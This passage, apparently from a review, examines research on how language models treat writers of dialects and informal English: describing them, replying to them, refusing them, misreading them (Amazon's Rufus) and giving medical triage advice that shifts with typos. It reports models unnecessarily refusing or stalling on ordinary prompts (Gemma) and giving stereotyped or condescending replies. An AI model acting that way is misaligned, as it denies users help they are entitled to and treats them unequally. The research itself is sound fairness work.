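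Harvey and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these pairs for matched guise probing. The criticism is strongest for adjectives such as "rude" and "aggressive", which swearing would make more likely in any dialect. It seems weaker for "lazy", though informality could plausibly affect that too.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would be ordinary tweets by people who don't write in African American English, because those are about as informal. Hofmann and colleagues did something close to this with their unpaired tweets, and they report broadly the same results as for the paired ones. The two groups of unpaired tweets differ in subject, and perhaps in swearing as well. But Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including "finna" for "going to" and "be" for habitual actions, and every one strengthened the stereotypes,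 which swearing can't easily explain. The direction of the effect is therefore probably right, but its size in the paired tweets can't be attributed to dialect alone.

They also tested text in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with added noise. They report that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could account for the results. This limits what the study can show about poor users in general. If the models were reacting to something particular to African American English, the results are weak evidence of how they would treat someone who merely spells badly.

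### Newer tests of the same kind

Researchers have since repeated the exercise on later models, mostly with the same tweets. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to score each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. Given one tweet at a time, the models scored the dialect version lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, but the gaps were mostly small to moderate. The gap was among the largest for "articulation" and close to zero for "determination". One would expect roughly this pattern if the translators' tidier punctuation partly explained the gaps.

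When the models were given both versions side by side, the gaps grew for almost every trait. This matters for anyone who uses a model to rank applicants, but it is less relevant to users asking for help, because the model normally receives only one version of their message.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the tweets as African American English or Standard American English often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models gave more favourable descriptions when told the person's race. The two findings are compatible, because Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a text, not the race of a person. A model may have learned to speak well of Black people but not to rate African American English as highly as Standard American English.

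Abdullah and Orji (2026) come closer to testing status in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, which examines whether models react to the race a dialect suggests or to its prestige. African American English can't separate the two because it differs from standard English in both, so they added two varieties from one country, Nigeria. Schools and institutions use Nigerian Standard English, while many people in Nigeria and abroad dismiss Nigerian Pidgin as broken English. Ten open-weight models then judged the writers of 260 sentences as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates.

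On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English than after the standard American version and 13% more likely after Pidgin. They were about 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English. For tenants, African American English mainly made positive words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" less likely, by about 20%. Negative words were only about 3% more likely.

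This looks like a preference for prestigious English, whatever the writer's nationality, but there are reasons for caution. The effects were only modestly larger than those the researchers got by comparing "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue". The models sometimes associated a writer more strongly with two opposite traits, such as being a louder and a quieter roommate for a writer of Pidgin, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them, and the American sentences came from the same disputed tweets. The models also predicted Nigerian Standard English more easily than the standard American versions, so they may have preferred familiar text rather than prestigious English.

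Abdullah and Orji also argue that educated Nigerian English loses its advantage when the writer is a prospective neighbour or roommate. Their figures don't really support this. They averaged positive and negative adjectives together, and the average fell mainly because the negative ones became less likely, which is good for the writer.

### How native speakers rated ChatGPT's replies

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied the replies themselves. They collected informal messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. The messages were about everyday matters such as travel tips and family news. The researchers sent about 50 from each variety to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

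The model answered nearly everyone in standard English. The researchers counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. Replies to standard American messages contained 78% as many of these features as the messages, compared with 72% for standard British English, 16% for Indian English, 3% for African American English and 2% for Jamaican English. The replies tended towards American spelling even for British writers. Replying in standard English isn't obviously harmful, since people who write in dialect may be happy to read the standard variety, and many would find a reply in dialect odd.

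Fleisig and colleagues recruited at least eleven native speakers of each variety through Prolific. Each person read twelve messages in their own variety with a reply to each, and rated the replies on five-point scales for qualities such as stereotyping, condescension and how well the model had understood the message. GPT-3.5 wrote six of the replies with no instruction about style. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote three of the other six, with an instruction to match the style and tone of the message.

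| Rated quality | Eight other varieties compared with the two standard ones (GPT-3.5) | Change when GPT-3.5 imitated the user | Further change when GPT-4 did the imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 19% higher | 10% higher | 14% higher |
| Demeaning content | 25% higher | not significant | not significant |
| Condescension | 15% higher | not significant | not significant |
| Understanding of the message | 9% lower | 6% lower | 10% higher |

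The last two columns give the changes for the eight other varieties. The percentages are differences in average ratings, not shares of replies. For example, a rise in the average score for demeaning content from 1.6 to 2.0 on the five-point scale would be a 25% increase, but most replies might still seem harmless. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted blatant condescension in an unusual set of replies, Claude 3 Opus's refusals, while Fleisig and colleagues found a milder difference across ordinary conversation.

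Speakers of all eight varieties rated the replies as more condescending than speakers of the standard ones did, and the ratings were worst for Jamaican and Singaporean English. Speakers of every variety except African American English also saw more stereotyping, and African American English speakers rated the replies they received among the least demeaning. Fleisig and colleagues call this unexpected, given the other evidence of bias against the dialect, and wonder whether OpenAI had deliberately tried to improve these replies, though they don't know of any such effort. Replies to the eight varieties also scored about 10% higher for respect than replies to the standard ones. The researchers suggest that people may hear standard English as respectful, which would mean that the same formal style can seem both polite and patronising.

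Telling the model to imitate the user made its replies worse on balance. GPT-3.5's imitations were rated higher for stereotyping and lower for understanding, with no significant gain in warmth. GPT-4's imitations were rated warmer and better at understanding than GPT-3.5's, but also more stereotyped. One Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" of a reply "slightly cringeworthy", and a speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect. Others enjoyed the imitation, including a Nigerian participant who was glad that ChatGPT was almost "thinking and responding like people like me".

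These reactions help in judging the replies in which Claude 3 Opus copied Alexei's grammar. When a model adapts to a user's dialect, the user may see it as caricature even if the developer intended it as a courtesy. But imitation didn't significantly raise condescension ratings in this study, so people seem to distinguish a clumsy impression from being talked down to.

The abstract's statement that GPT-4 stereotypes more than GPT-3.5 applies only to replies in which GPT-4 was told to imitate the user. The raters saw no other GPT-4 replies, so the study provides no evidence about its ordinary ones. The imitations narrowed the gap between standard and other varieties by being more stereotyped towards speakers of standard English, for whom stereotyping ratings rose by 39%.

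A larger difficulty is that the test isn't paired. The Jamaican messages aren't translations of the American ones, and different people rated the replies to each. The messages included personal letters, Reddit posts and texts, which the researchers acknowledge varied in formality. Irish letters may prompt a different sort of reply from American posts about city life, and Jamaican raters may apply a different standard of condescension from American ones. Since Prolific operates mainly in richer countries, many raters of Kenyan or Nigerian English also lived far from most speakers of those dialects.

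However, the study includes the reactions of people who use the dialect, which a stricter experiment would probably lack. A researcher or a scoring program might miss condescension that a Jamaican reader notices at once. The results also point the same way for all eight varieties, which makes it less likely that one unusual set of letters or one unusually sensitive group of raters produced them. It seems reasonable to believe that GPT-3.5's tone was somewhat worse for these writers, without putting much weight on the exact percentages.

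### Stated race and dialect in one experiment

Haq and Saldías compared how models respond when users state their identity and when they write in a dialect. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked two small open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond in one sentence. In three versions of the prompt, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In two others, the user gave no description but wrote the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. The sixth version was in standard English with no description of the user.

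Qwen never refused, so everything the study found about refusals comes from Gemma. Its refusal rates over 2,201 prompts were:

| Description of the user | Language of the instruction | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard English | 4.5% |
| None | African American English | 5.4% |
| None | Singlish | 0.8% |
| White male sales executive | Standard English | 20.7% |
| Singaporean male sales executive | Standard English | 18.8% |
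| Black male sales executive | Standard English | 28.9% |

A user who said he was Black was refused over five times as often as one who wrote in African American English. The paper presents this as evidence that dialect reduces refusals, and its statistical model estimates a refusal rate near zero for dialect. In the raw counts, however, Gemma refused the instruction in African American English slightly more often than the plain one in standard English, and only the Singlish version was refused less often than the plain one. Most of the gap between stated race and African American English therefore comes from the stated profile raising refusals. Even the user who said he was a White sales executive was refused over four times as often as one who said nothing about himself.

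Describing the user as Black rather than White, a one-word change to the prompt, did raise the refusal rate by about eight percentage points. It is less clear why a profile of any kind should matter so much. The statement that the user needed help can't be the whole explanation, because the dialect prompts included it too. Perhaps the job in the profile was a distraction. Akpinar and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse when a question doesn't suit the person asking, and a sales executive has no obvious reason to ask about anarchism in Algeria. When Gemma did answer that prompt for the Black user, it mentioned the job, adding "Good luck with your sales work."

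Hardly any of the refusals were about safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright statements that the model couldn't or wouldn't answer. In the rest, it typically asked the user to provide the full prompt or finish the sentence. Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user leaves without an answer and has to try again. That is a reasonable way to measure service, but asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is a fairly natural response, and much less serious than refusing to discuss a subject with someone because of who they are. Many of these refusals might disappear if the questions were complete.

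Haq and Saldías also used a program to estimate how negatively each reply portrayed its subject, and compared the replies with the original Wikipedia text. Replies to users with a stated Black or Singaporean identity were slightly less negative than replies to the White user. Replies to dialect were slightly more negative than replies to the plain instruction. Haq and Saldías describe the dialect replies as less sanitised, meaning that they softened unpleasant facts less.

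The shifts were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies to African American English were 0.006 more negative than replies to plain standard English, and replies to Singlish were 0.016 more negative. The paper illustrates the difference with blunter replies about a former congressman's conviction, but the appendix attributes one of the quoted phrases to the plain standard English prompt, and Gemma's reply to the Singlish version didn't mention a crime. It is also unclear which reply serves the user better. Someone who wants to know what happened may prefer the blunt one, and bluntness is hard to call a harm unless it turns into hostility.

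Replies to dialect also resembled the Wikipedia text slightly more closely than replies to users who stated the corresponding identity. The paper treats closer resemblance as better quality, but a reply can resemble the text and still contain errors. Several replies about the congressman, to both dialect and standard English, got his years in office wrong.

The design supports only narrow conclusions about dialect. The instruction was in dialect, but the unfinished sentence that followed was in standard English, so the models never had to work out what a dialect speaker was asking about. The researchers also wrote only one instruction for each dialect, with help from a language model, so each dialect's results depend on a single wording, as the results for Jimmy did. Every user with a stated profile was a sales executive, which if anything suggested that the user was not poor.

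### How all three results can hold

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked the model to describe a writer, Fleisig and colleagues had people rate the manner of its replies, and Haq and Saldías recorded whether it completed a sentence. When the tenant writes in dialect about a deposit, the model might associate the message with an unreliable person, readily answer the question, and do so in a tone that the tenant finds patronising.

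Models may also respond differently to stated race and to dialect because developers train them to be careful when a prompt names a racial group. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback, and found that the later model described Black people much more favourably when the prompt named their race. Its associations with African American English hardly changed. They argue that common training sets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and standard English equally, and other researchers have found that reward models tend to prefer standard English. Training models to be careful about named groups could explain why GPT-4 used flattering adjectives and Gemma hesitated when a prompt stated a race, and why neither did so in response to dialect.

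This explanation fits the gap between Gemma's treatment of the Black and White profiles, but not the much larger effect of having a profile at all. It also doesn't explain why Qwen never refused. Developers train their models differently, so a behavior found in one model may not exist in another. In much larger tests, Tonneau and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the effects of dialect and of stated race, which is another reason not to expect one mechanism to explain all the results.

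The studies also used different models from different years. Hofmann and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues both tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI's current models have long surpassed, and Gemma-3-12B is far smaller than the models behind the main chatbots. Nobody has yet measured all three outcomes using the same messages and the same model, so we can't tell whether a model that rates a writer less favorably also helps that writer less. Gemma refused messages in standard and African American English at nearly equal rates, which is some reason to doubt that the two go together in models as they often do in people.

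The tenant most needs a correct answer, but these studies barely measure correctness. The closest measure is in Fleisig and colleagues' survey, where speakers of the eight varieties rated GPT-3.5's understanding 9% lower than speakers of the standard ones did. Misreading a question about a deposit could do more harm than misreading a message about a holiday, because the tenant could go to the wrong office or miss the deadline.

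## Amazon's shopping assistant asked in six varieties of English

Harvey and colleagues looked for misreadings of this kind in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which had been available to all its US customers since September 2024. Rufus answered questions about products, compared them and helped people find their orders. Amazon built it on its own language model and connected it to product pages and customer reviews, so earlier tests of GPT models gave little idea of how it would handle dialect.

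Their method, which they hope other auditors will reuse, is to choose a chatbot, collect prompts that its users might really send, rewrite them in several dialects, send them all, and score the replies. Their prompts were 30 questions that Amazon had published, some as suggestions and some as examples of what shoppers were asking. Most were general, such as "What to consider when buying headphones?", and a few were about the shopper's own orders. Six were about a particular product, which the researchers asked on that product's page.

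The researchers translated each question from standard English into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard version. They then made every version less formal in three steps, first changing it to lower case, then also removing the punctuation, and finally adding typos such as doubled or swapped letters. Thirty questions in six varieties at four levels of formality make 720 prompts. The researchers entered these in Amazon's app by hand and cleared the chat history each time. They sent each prompt only once because Rufus consistently gave the same reply to the same prompt. No prompt mentioned money or schooling, so the written cue was dialect grammar, sometimes combined with careless typing.

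### How Multi-VALUE makes dialect

Harvey and colleagues say it would have been better to have dialect speakers write the questions, but that is slow and expensive. They used Multi-VALUE (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), a program that applies grammatical rules to turn standard English into any of 50 dialects. The rules come from an atlas where linguists have recorded how common each feature is in each variety. The program finds the places in a sentence where a rule could apply and applies it with a fixed probability: 100% for a feature that the atlas lists as obligatory, 60% for one that is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% for a rare one. In an example from *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025), one rule turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying", and the full set for African American English turns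 it into "She always be studying".

Ziems and colleagues asked native speakers of ten dialects to check the results. Individually, 90 of the 92 rules that the speakers saw often enough to judge were right at least 85% of the time. But several rules can apply to the same sentence, which makes a mistake more likely. Speakers of Indian English accepted 66.1% of the questions that the program had changed, while speakers of Chicano English accepted 82.7%.

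The program also changes prompts far more for some dialects than for others. The atlas lists one pervasive feature for Chicano English and 19 for Appalachian English. In the Rufus audit, the program left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, but it changed some Appalachian prompts so much that Harvey and colleagues discarded them and ran it again.

### Which varieties got worse replies

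The researchers scored every reply on two measures. They marked a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it didn't have the information. They marked it as incorrect if it contained a factual error, as when Rufus interpreted "Olde TVs", a typo for OLED TVs, as televisions with a vintage look. For questions about a particular product, they counted a reply as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page. For questions about past orders, a correct reply had to link to the customer's order page.

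| Variety | More unsure than standard English | More incorrect than standard English | Native speakers who checked Multi-VALUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachian | not significant | not significant | 4 |
| Chicano | not significant | not significant | 29 |
| African American | not significant | significant | 1 |
| Indian | significant | significant | 11 |
| Singaporean | significant | significant | 0 |

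Rufus had the clearest problems with Indian and Singaporean English, but the prompts in those varieties are also the most doubtful. If Indian speakers reject a third of the program's questions, Rufus may have done badly partly because it received sentences that nobody would write. No Singaporean checked the program. The good result for Chicano English is weak evidence too, since Rufus often received the same words as in the standard version. The sample is also effectively smaller than 720, because the four versions of a question differ only in case, punctuation and typos.

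The highest rates of both failures occurred in dialect prompts with typos, and Harvey and colleagues conclude that typos make the dialect gap worse. However, when they compared these prompts with standard English prompts that also had typos, the only significant difference was that replies to Singaporean English were more often incorrect.

### The missing verb

Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Linguists call this zero copula. When the verb was present in questions about a particular product, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the verb was missing, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%) because it searched for other products instead of answering.

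This is the most convincing result in the audit. The 108 questions with the verb were about the same six products and included other dialect wordings and typos. Rufus handled nearly all of them, so unusual wording alone doesn't explain the result. The result also depends less on Multi-VALUE than the others do, because dropping the verb is a well-documented feature of real speech and anyone can check whether the program dropped it correctly.

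If each wording appeared at all four levels of formality, the 36 cases included only nine different wordings. They are enough to show that Rufus had a serious problem with this construction, but not to establish that the failure rate for shoppers in general is 69%.

A single construction can still have a large effect. If all 36 prompts were in African American or Singaporean English, which together had 240 prompts, these 25 incorrect replies alone were about 10% of all replies in those two varieties. But the missing verb can't explain the result for Indian English, because the atlas doesn't list it as common there.

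### Prejudice or failed comprehension

Rufus seems to have failed because it did not identify the prompts as questions. "This jacket machine washable" looks like the keywords that people type into a shop's search box, and a search is a sensible response to keywords. A question mark would have helped, but half of the prompts had no punctuation. Amazon would need to fix something different if Rufus had interpreted the questions correctly but given worse answers because of prejudiced associations of the kind that Hofmann and colleagues found.

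Prejudice against a dialect should also make answers worse when the dialect is obvious but the question is easy to follow. Rufus's low failure rate on product questions that include the verb is some evidence against such prejudice, at least for those questions. A more direct test would put a greeting in dialect before a question in standard English. If the answers got worse, the grammar of the question couldn't be the reason. The audit can't rule out other kinds of prejudice, since the researchers didn't score tone.

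If the problem is comprehension, the remedy is to train the model on sentences that leave out the verb. Harvey and colleagues expect this could greatly improve the service for people who write in African American or Singaporean English. Ziems and colleagues showed that such training can work, at least on text generated by their own program. RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 81.8 on standard English questions about a passage but 76.6 on the same questions in African American English. After training on questions in the dialect, it scored 81.1 on the dialect versions.

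Such training would not fix a model that reads a tenant's message correctly and then judges the tenant to be unreliable. But it would also help people who don't speak the dialect. Without it, a lawyer who types "this jacket machine washable" in a hurry would presumably get a list of other jackets too.

Newer models can at least spot the missing verb. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked models whether each of 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of the dialect contained any of five features, including the missing verb. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.62 to 0.65, but with the standard instructions its main error was reporting features that weren't there, and it missed only about 8% of the real ones. But the researchers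 gave the models a definition and told them what to look for, which is easier than understanding a stranger's question without help.

A model may not need to recognise a user's dialect to understand their request. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored only about 0.70 at identifying which variety of English a user was writing, and argues that a model that can't do this can't reliably understand the user. That seems too strong, since a shop assistant can explain how to wash a jacket without knowing whether the customer is Canadian or Nigerian.

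### Quiz and reasoning questions in dialect

Dialect also modestly reduced a model's accuracy in a test outside shopping. Pan and colleagues, who include one of the Rufus auditors, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite three large sets of quiz questions in other varieties of English. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points lower in African American English than in standard English, and 1.6 to 3.1 points lower in Singaporean English.

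The paper's abstract reports a much larger fall, of up to 20%, because it counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On those questions, the score can only go down. On the hardest quiz, a small model called Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, but its accuracy fell by 21.6 points on the questions it had answered correctly in standard English. It must have gained about as many correct answers on the other questions, as one would expect from a model that is often guessing.

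Pan and colleagues also applied the grammatical rules one at a time. Three rules caused much of the loss: dropping "to be" before a noun, using "y'all", and saying "it's" where standard English has "there's". Each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss on questions where it could apply and which the model had answered correctly in standard English. So the missing verb seems to cause problems outside Amazon too, though in a multiple-choice quiz it is at least clear that the model has to give an answer.

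People who speak the dialect produce harder tests than the program does. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that no essential information had gone missing. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, has a correct answer for every problem. The researchers ran their tests in late 2024, and these are some of the percentages of problems solved:

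| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |

Lin and colleagues found that all the models did worse in dialect, and that the drop was significant for every one except Llama 3 8B. The average score fell from 59.7% to 52.9%.

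About four fifths of GPT-4o's total loss came from planning problems, which involve working out how long a set of tasks will take when some can run at the same time. Its score on these fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in dialect. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it solved 66.2% of the same dialect problems, so it must have been able to understand many of those it had got wrong. Perhaps the dialect wording made GPT-4o less likely to work through the steps without being told to. That would be a different failure from Rufus's, and the step-by-step prompt seems to fix much of it.

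Unfamiliar grammar doesn't explain the whole gap either. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard problems until the text was as hard for a model to predict as the dialect version. The larger models still did better on the text with typos than on the dialect. They also did better on dialect produced by rules like Multi-VALUE's than on dialect written by people. Lin and colleagues think the rules miss ordinary turns of phrase, such as "wrap it up" where the standard version of a programming problem said "encode the answer".

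Another possible explanation is that the original problems were in the models' training data. ReDial's problems come from well-known public benchmarks, so the models may have partly memorized the answers. Adding typos or applying grammatical rules keeps most of the familiar wording, but a person who rewrites the whole problem removes it. Testing the models on new standard English versions, written by people with the same freedom to rephrase, would show how much of the loss is due to dialect.

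*The Dialect Tax* (2026) repeated the comparison with a modified version of ReDial and models newer than those of 2024, including GPT-5.5, and found that every model family still reasoned less well in African American English. It also tested one possible cause, which is that models read text in chunks and may break up unfamiliar spellings awkwardly. Making them read one character at a time didn't consistently help, as the accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

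### Too much dialect or too little

These results make it hard to say whether the Rufus audit overstates or understates the problem. The program can overdo a dialect. The models that Ziems and colleagues tested did slightly worse on its Indian English than on a version that native speakers had corrected. Real speakers may also use these features less often. In the interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues studied, only 32 of 500 turns had a missing "to be", and 37 of the 100 excerpts contained none of the five features. Not every turn gave the speaker a chance to drop the verb, but someone typing a question to a company might well be more formal than someone chatting with a friend.

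But the program also leaves out most of what distinguishes a dialect besides grammar, including its vocabulary. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, describes a radio presenter who phoned Derby City Council's AI assistant and used local words such as "mardy", meaning complaining. The assistant struggled to understand her. Multi-VALUE would never produce a question like hers. Harvey and colleagues caution that their results are evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, not against the people who speak it.

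### A copy of Rufus

Entering hundreds of prompts by hand is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also tried building a copy of Rufus that a program could question automatically. They gave GPT-4o-mini a set of instructions they found online, which someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. They couldn't confirm that the instructions were genuine, and they had no access to Amazon's own model. The copy couldn't look up products, so they scored its 1,620 replies only for unsureness.

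The copy also gave unsure replies more often when the prompt was in dialect. On identical prompts, its replies matched Rufus's over 90% of the time in whether they were unsure, but two chatbots that are rarely unsure will match most of the time by chance. If each were unsure in a random 5% of its replies, they would match 90.5% of the time. More usefully, a model from another company showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to Amazon. The copy can't confirm the result about the missing verb, because it couldn't consult a product page or search the shop.

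### What Amazon has changed

Amazon doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the audit. Burke's December 2025 article on the findings for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle quotes Harvey but includes no comment from the company. Amazon knew that dialect could be a problem. Three of its employees helped write the Multi-VALUE paper, and an Amazon grant for research on fairness in Alexa partly funded the work.

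The product has changed a good deal. According to Amazon, the assistant now chooses between several models for each question, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and has had more than 50 technical upgrades and new features. Amazon doesn't mention dialect in its description. In May 2026 it renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping". Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that over 400 million people had used the assistant within a year.

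Better models may have solved the problem with the missing verb, but another change could have made it worse. Shoppers used to click an icon to open Rufus, so anyone who opened it probably had a question. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), the new assistant answers in the main search bar by default, depending on the context. The software therefore has to tell questions from keywords in the same box, and a question without its verb looks a lot like keywords. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit since the change, though a first check would take only a few minutes. A tester could enter one of Amazon's sample questions, "Is this water bottle dishwasher safe?", without the first word.

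## Typos and informal language in messages from patients

A model that misjudges a patient's message might advise someone with a serious illness to stay at home. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their advice when the wording of a message changes but the medical facts stay the same.

The researchers used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a short medical record and a question from the patient, and 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. They left out conditions that affect only one sex, so that a patient's gender shouldn't change the right advice. They tested four models, all now well out of date: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 (8B and 70B), and Palmyra-Med, which was built for medicine.

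The researchers altered each message in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender. They made the tone uncertain, with phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe", or colourful, with words such as "wow" and "really". The other five changes affected only the typing: exclamation marks in place of full stops, all capitals, all lower case, extra spaces, and typos. None of the changes labelled the patient as poor. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the typos and extra spaces simulate patients with limited English or little experience of technology.

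The typos aren't very realistic. A program inserted or replaced letters at random in 3% of positions, so in the published example a patient has had a rash "over the pastV feWw days" and asks about "somekthing else". Real misspellings usually follow the sound of a word or the layout of the keyboard, and someone with limited English is more likely to drop an article or use the wrong tense. The test therefore shows how random noise affects models' answers, but it is only weak evidence of how models respond to people who write badly.

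### Three measures of changed advice

The researchers told each model to act as a doctor and either recommend treatment or say what other information it needed. They ran every message three times at a temperature of 0.7 so that replies could vary. Llama 3 8B then extracted the answers to three yes-or-no questions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test.

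For each question, the researchers calculated three rates. The treatment shift rate is the share of cases in which the altered message gets a different answer from the original, in either direction. The reduced care rate counts only the cases in which the altered message gets less care, for example when the model advises managing at home in response to the altered message but not the original. The reduced care error rate counts the reductions that doctors would consider mistakes, as a share of the cases for which the researchers had a doctor's answer. They had a doctor's answer for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

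Suppose ten patients write in and the model tells four of them to manage at home. After the researchers add typos, it gives this advice to two more patients and stops giving it to one of the original four. Doctors have judged eight of the ten cases, including the two patients newly told to manage at home, and think one of those two needed to be seen. Suppose the researchers then rerun the original messages and two answers change anyway, one of them towards less care, though the doctors agree that this patient can stay at home.

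| Measure | Original and typos | Original run twice | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment shift rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 points |
| Reduced care rate | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 points |
| Reduced care error rate | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 12.5 points |

Two answers would probably have changed without any typos, so Gourabathina and colleagues report only the rise over repeated runs on the unchanged text.

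### What each change did

These are the rises in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages:

| Change to the message | Home care: advice changed | Home care: care reduced | Home care: wrongly reduced | Visit: advice changed | Visit: care reduced | Visit: wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 1.73 | 4.07 | 3.29 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
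| Uncertain tone | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 | 1.84 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| Colourful tone | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.77 | 3.64 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 1.65 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 3.14 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 0.94 | 3.95 | 2.40 |
| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 | 1.32 | 3.85 | 2.89 |
| Capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 | 2.08 | 2.80 | 1.28 |

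Typos changed the advice about home care 7 percentage points more often than repeated runs did, or in about 15 more of the 208 messages. But they led to recommendations for less care only 0.96 points more often, about two messages, which was not significant. The only other figure in the table that the researchers don't mark as significant is the 1.08 points for wrongly discouraged visits. Typos did significantly raise the rate of wrongly advising home care, but of the nine changes, they had the smallest effect on all four measures of reduced care, smaller even than swapping the patient's gender. Effects on tests and other resources were mostly smaller, and typos didn't significantly reduce care there either.

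Colourful language had the largest effects on home-care advice, at 12.9 points for changed advice and 6.5 for reduced care. This may be partly because it altered more of the text. It made the messages 10 to 15% longer, while typos hardly affected their length, and Yang and colleagues found that larger rewordings change more answers. The tone may also carry information. The colourful version of the message about the rash begins "Oh god", and a doctor might reasonably wonder whether that patient is in more distress.

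Typos mostly made the models stop recommending home care, if the treatment shift rate and the reduced care rate are both shares of all cases, as their definitions imply. The shift rate counts changes in both directions, so subtracting the reduced care rate from it leaves the changes towards more care. Typos raised these by about 6 points, and changes towards less care by 1 point. MIT News misreads the shift rate when it describes the results as a rise of 7 to 9% in suggestions that patients manage at home.

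The same subtraction shows that colourful language shifted home-care advice about equally in both directions. Lower case raised shifts towards less care by 5.2 points and shifts towards more care by only 0.8, so it may have been worse for patients than misspelling. Averaged over all nine changes to the messages, the two directions almost cancel out, at 3.8 points towards less caution about home care and 3.9 towards more.

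By the same calculation, however, all nine changes made the models less likely to recommend a visit, by about 1 to 7 points. Typos had the smallest effect, and extra spaces, lower case and the gender swap had the largest. These figures are rough because each combines two uncertain estimates.

The researchers also report that overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, presumably because the altered wording corrected about as many mistakes as it caused. But the new mistakes could still harm patients whom the model wrongly sends home. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that too little care can delay life-saving treatment, while too much mainly adds to the use of health services. Such mistakes have become a more pressing concern since January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a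 clinician.

A further run with the temperature at zero is largely inconclusive. The researchers assumed that advice on the unchanged text would never vary at this setting, and they report that the changes altered 24% of the advice on average. But their table also lists a rate of 24% for the unchanged text, and 24.8% for home-care advice after typos. Typos therefore altered either about a quarter of the home-care advice or almost none of it, depending on whether the assumption or the table is right.

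### Bias against poor writers or general fragility

A model is fragile if any small change in wording can shift its answers, for better or worse. It has a directed bias if a particular signal, such as bad spelling, consistently makes its help worse. Either can harm patients. A developer could reduce fragility by making the model's answers more consistent when messages are reworded, but a directed bias might remain if the model has learned to associate bad spelling with people who need less care.

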